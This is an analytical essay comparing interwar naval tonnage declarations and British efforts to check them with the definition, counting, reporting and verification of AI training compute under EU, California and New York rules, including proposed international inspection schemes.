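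In Britain the Director of Naval Construction, whose department designed the navy's ships, also assessed foreign ones. A constructor could work out the block coefficient that a declaration implied and compare it with those of other ships. The table does this for seven ships. The first German dimensions come from Warshipsresearch's summary of the notice for *Scharnhorst*, and the next two from its *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* (2025) and *Characteristics of German pocket battleship Admiral Graf Spee* (2025). The rest come from a list that McMurtrie, the naval correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, published in *German Navy* in 1941.

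| Ship | Declared or published tons | Length × beam × draught, feet | Implied block coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 741 × 98 × 24.6 | 0.51 |
| *Admiral Hipper* | 10,000 | 640 × 70 × 15.4 | 0.51 |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* | 10,000 | 596 × 71 × 16.4 | 0.50 |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 792 × 118 × 26 | 0.50 |
| *Littorio* | 35,000 | 762 × 106 × 28 | 0.54 |
| *Lion* (British design) | 40,000 | 781 × 105 × 30 | 0.57 |
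| *King George V* | 35,000 | 740 × 103 × 27.7 | 0.58 |

The four German figures are very close, although the ships ranged from cruisers to a battleship. A constructor who compared *Bismarck* only with earlier German declarations would have found nothing odd. The British battleships had much fuller hulls. If *Bismarck* had been as full as *King George V*, its reported dimensions would have given about 40,300 tons.

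That comparison could raise suspicion of a false declaration but not prove one. A fast ship often has a finer hull than a slow one, and the published draughts may not all refer to the standard condition. McMurtrie also warned that the British lengths followed a different convention, which made them shorter. This hardly matters for *King George V*, whose overall length was only 745 feet.

### *Gorizia* at Gibraltar, 1936

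Seeing a ship in dry dock removed most of these uncertainties. In August 1936, an aviation fuel explosion blew out part of the bow of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* off Spain during the civil war, and the ship put into Gibraltar for urgent repairs. Dockyard workers and naval staff there could see that it was well over its declared weight and told their superiors, according to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog. A contributor to the online discussion *WWII* says that British naval constructors observed the shape of the hull in dock.

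Neither account gives the tonnage the British calculated or names a document, but the circumstances make the basic claim believable. With the hull out of the water, a constructor could measure its width at different heights and work out its volume up to any draught. The draught on arrival would then give the ship's weight that day, and the only large unknown was the load.

The British could have established that *Gorizia* was over the 10,000-ton limit without knowing its exact load. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives 11,683 long tons standard and 14,301 at full load, so fuel and other liquids outside the standard figure weighed at most about 2,600 tons. If the ship weighed more than 12,600 tons on arrival, excluding any floodwater, it was over the limit however full its tanks were. *Gorizia* would have exceeded that weight with little more than a third of this load aboard.

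The evidence was therefore better than any the British had on a German or Japanese ship, and the Washington treaty still bound Italy. Last Stand on Zombie Island reports that the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with the Italian government.

### Two answers for *Mogami*

Foreign navies had no such chance with *Mogami*. In July 1937 an item in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, summarised by Warshipsresearch (2017), gave the ship's dimensions as 630 by 60 by 18 feet. It described the long, wide hull and shallow draught as characteristic of Japanese shipbuilding, and said that problems on the first trials had delayed the ship.

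At the declared 8,500 tons, those dimensions imply a block coefficient of only 0.44. With the coefficient implied by Germany's declared figures, the ship would have displaced about 9,900 tons, and with a coefficient of 0.55, about 10,700. Its actual displacement was about 9,500 tons as designed and 11,200 after rebuilding. But a reader could not be sure that the 18-foot draught referred to the standard condition. If it included the weight of fuel, the standard displacement would have been lower than these estimates. The news of trouble on trials could also have supported Japan's declaration, since a cruiser carrying fifteen guns on 8,500 tons might well have been too lightly built.

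In October 1942 the American Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) listed the Japanese cruisers' official displacement as 8,500 tons but estimated it at 14,000. It correctly listed ten 8-inch guns, which had replaced the fifteen 6.1-inch ones. If the estimate meant standard displacement, it was about 2,000 tons too high, since the rearmed ships had a standard displacement of about 12,000 tons. It was closer to their weight with fuel aboard.

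The 14,000-ton estimate is inconsistent with the mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches given on the same page. At that draught, the hull would have to fill 88 per cent of a rectangular block of the same length, beam and draught, a block coefficient of 0.88. No fast cruiser has a hull that full. At a coefficient of 0.55, the ship would have needed a draught of nearly 24 feet. The compilers had evidently corrected the tonnage but kept a draught that suited the tonnage Japan declared.

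They also did not apply the correction to similar ships. The Division of Naval Intelligence page that kept Japan's figure of 9,850 tons for *Takao* and *Atago* lists them as 20 feet longer than *Mogami* at the waterline and more than 2 feet wider, with the same number of 8-inch guns. A September page by the Division of Naval Intelligence (1942) lists the German ship *Lützow*, formerly *Deutschland*, at 10,000 tons standard and 13,483 normal. If "normal" had its usual American meaning, with two-thirds of the fuel aboard, the ship's full fuel load would have to be more than 5,200 tons of oil to explain the difference. That is about twice what its diesels would have burned on a voyage of 10,000 miles at 20 knots, so the standard figure was almost certainly Germany's old declaration.

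### *Bismarck*, 1936 to 1942

Estimates of *Bismarck* took six years to approach the truth:

| Date | Who | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| July 1936 | German declaration | 35,000 tons |
| Early 1937 | Some British naval intelligence officers | More than declared |
| February 1939 | British and American constructors | Doubted the declared figure |
| May 1941 | A British officer who saw the ship sink | Nearer 50,000 tons |
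| September 1941 | McMurtrie | Perhaps 40,000 tons |
| August 1942 | American naval intelligence, for the sister ship *Tirpitz* | 41,500 tons |

The first two entries come from an unsigned article in Weapons and Warfare. Its details need some caution because it wrongly leaves ammunition out of standard displacement. The date of the declaration is also uncertain. On 9 December 1936 the First Lord, Sir Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that he had official information about two German battleships of 26,000 tons, but he attributed the news of a 35,000-ton ship to a "non-official German publication" (Hansard, 1936). Either Germany had not yet sent the declaration, or Hoare was keeping it confidential.

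According to Weapons and Warfare, the Director of Naval Construction noticed the wide beam and shallow draught but took them as a sign that Germany meant to use the ship in the Baltic, against the Soviet Union. This explanation would have been reasonable if the draught had really been 26 feet. The false figure therefore misled the Admiralty about the ship's purpose as well as its weight, and made it seem less of a threat to Britain's Atlantic trade. The title of Wark's *Baltic Myths and Submarine Bogeys* (1983), a study of British naval intelligence on Germany, suggests that he considered the Baltic theory a myth.

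By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division argued that the ship was probably larger and deeper in draught than declared, and able to raid far out at sea. Maiolo's *"I Believe the Hun is Cheating"* (1996), on the Admiralty's technical intelligence about the German navy, takes its title from this suspicion.

The launch of *Bismarck* in February 1939 brought better evidence. NavWeaps reports that British and American constructors doubted both the declared draught and the declared tonnage. Captain Troubridge, the former British naval attaché in Berlin, later recalled that a British diplomat in Hamburg thought the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should". A newly launched ship lacks much of its equipment, so it should float well above its standard draught. If *Bismarck* sat deeper than 26 feet at that stage, the declaration was false whatever the exact load. If it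 only sat deeper than expected for an incomplete ship, the diplomat's judgement depended on knowing what the builders had installed.

After the British sank *Bismarck* in May 1941, the Daily Express (1941) quoted an officer who thought it looked nearer 50,000 tons. McMurtrie objected that nobody could judge a ship's displacement accurately from its appearance at sea. He compared *Bismarck*'s published dimensions with those of other battleships and suggested that it might have displaced as much as 40,000 tons. His was the better estimate of standard displacement, even though his list contained the false draught. But the officer's figure was close to the ship's weight with full tanks, 49,136 tons according to NavWeaps, so the two estimates conflicted less than they seemed to.

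The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942) gives a displacement within 0.5 per cent of the NavWeaps figure for *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz*'s sister ship. It also lists a maximum draught of 33 feet 9 inches. Combined with the ship's length and beam and a block coefficient of 0.56, that draught gives about 50,500 tons. Anyone with this document could have calculated the loaded weight quite accurately, although Weapons and Warfare claims that the British did not know it until after the war.

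### Why suspicion seldom led to protest

The uncertainty of the estimates partly explains why Britain did not protest. In 1937 a naval constructor could defend any figure from 35,000 to 40,000 tons for *Bismarck*, depending on how full he assumed the hull's shape to be. Germany could have answered a protest by insisting that the hull was slender, and Britain would have needed the drawings or a dry dock to prove otherwise. Uncertainty does not explain the lack of a protest over *Gorizia*, however, since the British had that ship in their own dock.

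Designers also judged foreign ships by what they could build themselves. *Bismarck* had eight 15-inch guns and, as McMurtrie noted, about the same speed as Britain's new battleships, which had ten 14-inch guns on a nominal 35,000 tons, so *Bismarck*'s declared tonnage seemed possible. The extra weight was mostly in armour and internal structure, which outside observers could not see. The comparison was also unreliable because some foreign ships used as benchmarks, such as *Littorio*, had false declared tonnages too.

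The builders of a foreign ship that seemed too good for its declared weight might have been more skilful. German yards had saved hundreds of tons by welding, and Japan had tried light alloys and structural armour. Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), a study of American intelligence between the wars, argues that armed services noticed foreign innovations more readily when they were exploring similar ones themselves. A navy slow to weld large ships was therefore badly placed to judge how much weight welding could save.

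Britain's reasons for not protesting about *Gorizia* were probably mainly political. The Washington treaty had only four months left, so a protest could have achieved little before the limit lapsed. Britain also had an interest in bringing Italy into the new treaty of 1936. To protest, it would have had to admit that it had examined a damaged ship that came in for help.

Britain risked losing its whole naval agreement with Germany. Troubridge wrote in December 1936 that Germany would break it, as it had its other agreements, "when the time is ripe". According to Weapons and Warfare, the Director of Naval Intelligence and the commander of the Home Fleet saw this warning, but it was cut from the version sent to the Foreign Office, perhaps because the ambassador thought an attaché should keep to naval matters. The article adds that doubts about *Bismarck* were inconvenient for a government trying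 to appease Hitler, and that believing the declaration was cheaper. Britain laid down *King George V* on 1 January 1937, just as the doubts were growing. Accepting that Germany was building a much larger ship would have strengthened the case for redesigning a class that already cost about £7 million a ship.

Weapons and Warfare is too harsh on the Admiralty in calling this "blind faith". Germany understated the displacement of *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* by about 13,000 tons in total, but without the agreement's 35 per cent ratio it would have had no limit on its total tonnage. Historians have also defended the navy's wider policy. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* describes Maiolo's *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998) as a revisionist account in which Hitler ignored his naval staff and so played into British hands.

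The Admiralty had less reason to stay silent internally than in public, since Britain could have kept the agreement and still planned for a German battleship of 40,000 tons. According to NavWeaps, by the time *Bismarck* was ready for sea in August 1940, the Royal Navy accepted that no *King George V* could defeat it alone and planned to send its battleships against it in groups.

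## How training compute is defined, counted and declared

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Laws in Europe and the United States now use it to determine which models fall under their strictest rules. Each developer calculates the figure for its own models, as each navy calculated standard displacement for its own ships.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 10^21 operations in thirty days, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10^25.

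### Why laws count operations

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes tokens, the words and word fragments of its training text. More parameters and more tokens usually make a model more capable, and increasing either takes more operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour compute because it combines parameters and tokens in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know the approximate figure before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

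The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy". A model may take 10^24 operations to train and still only forecast weather or play chess. The relation between compute and ability also changes over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms and data quickly raise what a model can do at a given scale of training. Warship designers similarly put six times as much protection into *Algérie* as into *Duquesne* on the same 10,000 tons. The EU law calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (European Commission, *Recital 111*) and allows for the threshold to change.

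### The thresholds in December 2026

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations. This presumption brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* page defines the measure as the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training".

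That text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original number, though Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

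California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The European Commission can change the European threshold itself, but California's Department of Technology can only advise legislators on whom the law should cover, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

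According to JD Supra, New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, as well as some smaller models derived from them. Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect.

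The two states count integer (whole-number) operations, but the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones. The difference matters little at present because developers train their models mostly in floating point. A developer that switched to integer arithmetic could argue that much of its training fell outside the European count.

In all three laws, crossing the threshold changes which rules apply, as crossing the 10,000-ton line between cruisers and capital ships did in 1922. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would instead set a ceiling, banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would require official approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

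| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | H100 chips needed to reach it in 30 days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 10^22 | 10 | Approval and monitoring |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | 100 | One sign that a model is general-purpose |
| Draft agreement | 10^24 | 1,000 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 10,000 | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 100,000 | Frontier model |

### Counting from the model and from the chips

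Navies calculated a ship's displacement from the drawings and later from the water it displaced. Developers can likewise count operations from the design of the model or from the running time of the chips. The European Commission accepts either method. The first uses this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two occur as the token passes through the model, when each parameter multiplies a number and adds the result to a running total. About four more occur when the training program works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. One example in the guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

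The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Under the guidelines, this counts as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Any modern language model passes that test, since it has at least hundreds of millions of parameters. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, which the guidelines cite, used a stricter test that replaces the parameter count with the model's internal width, often several thousand. A model that reads 100,000 tokens at once can fail the stricter test, because a twelfth of 100,000 is about 8,300.

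The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. It is also the hardest of the four inputs to know. In another example, the Commission assumed 50 per cent for a model of one billion parameters that had used 370,000 hours of H100 time, and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That much compute would mean about 108 trillion training tokens by the first formula, but the largest training set in the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion. Most likely, either the chips ran well below 50 per cent or some of the hours went on other work.

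The guidelines allow for such problems by accepting an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, whereas a competent navy could weigh its own ship to within about one per cent. Under this rule, a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, for a model that actually used 1.1 × 10^25. To be sure of staying under the threshold, it would have to aim for about 7.7 × 10^24, much as American designers aimed well below 10,000 tons with their first treaty cruisers.

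### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published most of the inputs for both methods in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable model. The model is now old, but few developers have disclosed as much. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of work. In a 2025 paper on the model's hardware, the company's engineers reported utilisation of about 39 per cent.

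| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| From the chips | 2.664 million hours × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.39 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The results differ by about an eighth, well within the Commission's margin. Part of the gap probably comes from the computation that relates tokens to each other, which the first formula omits. Both results are also consistent with the estimate by Scher and colleagues of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further.

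The two methods are not independent, because engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model needed by the number the chips could have done at full speed. Their agreement therefore shows mainly that DeepSeek's figures for tokens, chip-hours and utilisation are consistent with one another.

Someone with less information could have got a very different answer. Using all 671 billion parameters in the first formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and far above the EU threshold. The guidelines offer that formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but a hurried reader could miss the restriction. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation instead of 39 per cent, as the Commission did, gives 4.7 × 10^24. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in a less precise 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice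 as high. The 39 per cent is a share of the lower peak, so applying it to the higher one would double the hardware figure to 7.4 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

### What goes into the count

DeepSeek's published chip-hours leave out its earlier research and experiments. Whether these should be included depends on the definition of training compute, just as *Nelson*'s tonnage depended on whether the water in its torpedo protection counted. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The American definitions are much shorter. The amended New York text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts the first training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant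 changes the developer later makes. California's wording is nearly the same.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Left out if only people learned from them | Not mentioned |
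| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model used as a teacher | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

**Experiments.** The guidelines exclude research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If a developer tries ten training recipes on small models to choose one for the main run, those trials do not count. The first half of an abandoned large run does count if the next run starts from its half-trained parameters. The rule is less clear when AI agents design the experiments and apply the results themselves, since no human has to learn anything. The American wording, "the original training run", seems to exclude trials too, though not explicitly.

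Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward step. If a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion, the guidelines count all 10 trillion. That comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40 per cent of the EU threshold. The guidelines count none of this compute if the developer makes the data public, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to publish it.

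This compute counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the lower threshold of 10^23. Under the guidelines, only operations that directly update the model's parameters count towards the lower threshold. The guidelines call both totals "training compute", as the London treaty used "standard displacement" for both submarines and surface ships.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate any private text the larger model wrote for it, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A developer can therefore transfer some of a 10^26 model's ability to a model whose declared compute is a small fraction of that. To address this, New York's original law covered a distilled model if its compute cost more than $5 million, JD Supra reports. The amended definition does not mention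 distillation, so on a plain reading only the compute from a distilled model's own training now counts.

The guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model, even after release. *Recital 111* suggests otherwise, because it describes the count as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". A model released at 9 × 10^24 and later given 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from its scores, would cross the threshold under the guidelines but arguably not under the recital.

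In the EU, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes responsible for the altered model if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. New York's law applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so it probably doesn't cover a small firm that adapts a very large one.

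The operations a model performs to answer users are not training, so all these totals exclude them, as standard displacement excluded fuel. Yet many models give better answers when they use more of these operations to work through a problem at length. At two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of 20,000 tokens. A billion such answers would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half as much as its training, but would not change its declared figure.

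### Who reports the figure

In the EU, the developer should estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold of 10^25, it must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks. If not, it should track its compute and notify the office later if the total will pass the threshold. In the notice, the developer gives the total to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it reached that figure. The 1936 naval treaty also required countries to give details of a ship before building began, but unlike the EU guidelines, it then imposed a four-month wait.

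A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, but it must supply the evidence and comply with the extra duties until the European Commission agrees. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The counting rules in the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

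New York also leaves the calculation to the developer. A company comes under the act as soon as it starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 operations, so coverage depends on its own plans. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The New York State Assembly's list of required contents includes the release date, the languages, the intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of risk assessments, but not the amount of compute. A reader would learn that the model had passed the threshold, but not whether it had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations or ten times as many.

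## Checking declared compute, compared with checking tonnage

Most leading AI developers do not publish how much compute they used to train each model, although Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they know the figures and could release them right away. Outsiders must estimate the figure, obtain the developer's records or inspect the chips.

### Outside estimates

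The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known estimates of compute. Its *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 models, and its *Estimation* explains how the group fills in missing figures. The group prefers to calculate compute from details of the model. If it can't, it uses details of the chips, usually assuming 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. When both are secret, it can estimate compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

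This last method assumes an ordinary level of efficiency. If a developer can reach the same scores with a third of the usual compute, the estimate will be three times the true figure. British designers made a similar assumption when they judged *Bismarck*'s declared weight by what they could build themselves.

Epoch AI rates each estimate by how far off it could be, with 90 per cent confidence. The last column applies these margins to an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

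| Rating | Possible error, either way | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 |

All three ranges include the EU's threshold of 10^25, so even a "confident" estimate could not show whether such a model was above it. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the "speculative" class because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Outsiders estimated the tonnage of warships much more accurately. McMurtrie's 1941 figure of 40,000 tons for *Bismarck* was only about 8 per cent too low, although he was working from a false draught.

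Knowing how many chips a company has does not help much in checking the compute it declares for a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* names OpenAI as the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in terms of electrical power. The figure was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. A training run of that size would therefore use about half a per cent of OpenAI's annual capacity, far less than the uncertainty in the total.

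### Records that regulators can demand

The European Commission can request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act, rather than rely on such estimates. The Act also requires developers to keep a record of the compute, time and energy used in training, and the Commission can fine a developer for a false or misleading answer. With the number of parameters, tokens and chip-hours, its staff could calculate the training compute by both standard methods and see whether the results agree.

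Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Such an evaluation would be a weaker check on compute, because a finished model shows how many parameters it has but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

Other companies' records could help expose a false figure. A run of 10^26 operations in thirty days needs about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's formula takes 700 watts for each chip, multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and adds 8 per cent for cooling and other losses. The run would draw about 138 megawatts, as much as some 110,000 American homes. The electricity supplier would have a record of that, and so would the cloud company if the developer rented the chips. But a data centre that answers users' questions also draws a lot of power, so the electricity bill alone would not show that training took place.

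California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and would probably have to obtain compute records through an ordinary investigation. The naval powers had even less access to each other's records, since none of their treaties let one government demand another's weight calculations.

### Inspection between states

A government can use these powers only within its own borders, and it might help its own companies hide a violation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways rival states could check each other. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, and that developers keep a record of how they trained it. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether the copies matched the record. In a study of nuclear arms control the same year, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation,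 verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a fuller scheme, based partly on interviews with 18 experts. An inspecting state would have to establish four things: that the other side made its declared models in the way it claims, that those models obey the rules, that its known data centres did no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheat would choose whichever of these was easiest to get around, so the weakest check limits the whole system. The report describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence:

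| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Needs research, and some existing chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the total work with the declared work, and repeat samples of it | Needs research and separate trusted computers |
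| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies collect evidence | Already possible, but others cannot easily check the results |

The three methods available now depend on people. They work best when many employees know about a violation and at least one is willing to report it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

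Suppose inspectors estimate from sensor readings that a data centre could have performed 10^25 operations in a month, and the developer can account for 7 × 10^24. The gap might come from secret training or from chips running slowly. To tell which, inspectors would need to know how efficiently those chips could have done the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list determining this as an unsolved problem.

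Scher and colleagues would not wait for this research. Under their draft agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls to build into them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach its ceiling of 10^24. The plan needs less new technology than the six layers but is far more intrusive, and its designers accept that inspections might leak sensitive information.

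It also depends on finding the chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. But trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to an earlier issue by Stewart (2026). At a typical 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that would buy some 96,000 H100s, almost enough to reach 10^26 operations in a month. Trade records apparently revealed the smuggling only after the chips had gone.

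A state could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Britain reasoned the same way in 1938, when Japan would not say how large its battleships were.

### Where compute behaves like tonnage

In both systems, the owner calculates the figure, and the definition leaves out something valuable. Standard displacement excludes a ship's fuel, and declared compute excludes the computing an AI model uses to answer users. Excluding that computing matters more as answers become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so developers can afford to let models work longer on each problem.

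A limit also encourages designers to build up to it. The evidence for this is strong for cruisers but weak for compute. Of the 45 large-gunned ships in the London treaty's allowances, 39 matched the 10,000-ton ceiling. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. But Anthropic added that many had used "considerably less", which does not look like an attempt to get as close as possible. The thresholds now in force also impose duties rather than a ban, so developers have less to gain from staying just below them.

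AI developers are getting more out of each operation much faster than ship designers learned to get more out of each ton. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency rises about fourfold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the methods and data of 2019 to 2025 on small models. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of roughly 1.9 times a year.

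At these rates, a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2026 would match one that needed between 4 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26 in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. By contrast, in the six years between the cruisers *Duquesne* and *Algérie*, better engineering freed about a tenth of a ship's displacement for armour.

Progress may have become faster still in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how well each predicted unseen text from the company's own code before any later training. A lower loss is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a year of the earlier progress takes less than two months.

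These are rates per year, though, so they combine the effects of larger training runs and better methods and do not give the gain per operation. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, gw (2026) offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and then applied two years of research and a large stock of new chips at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that measurement error partly explains the curve's shape, but doubts it.

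Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Like the cruiser yardstick of 1929, this is meant to measure strength more directly than a raw total does. Both depend on details that favour some parties over others. Mowshowitz points out that developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

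Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens later in training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Training compute at least includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

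### Where it differs

When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* entered dry dock at Gibraltar, British constructors could measure the hull and work out its weight. Nobody can work out a finished model's training compute this way. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by the neutrons it gave off. AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour. Compute is easier to check than behaviour because it requires physical chips and electricity, but inspectors have to measure it during training.

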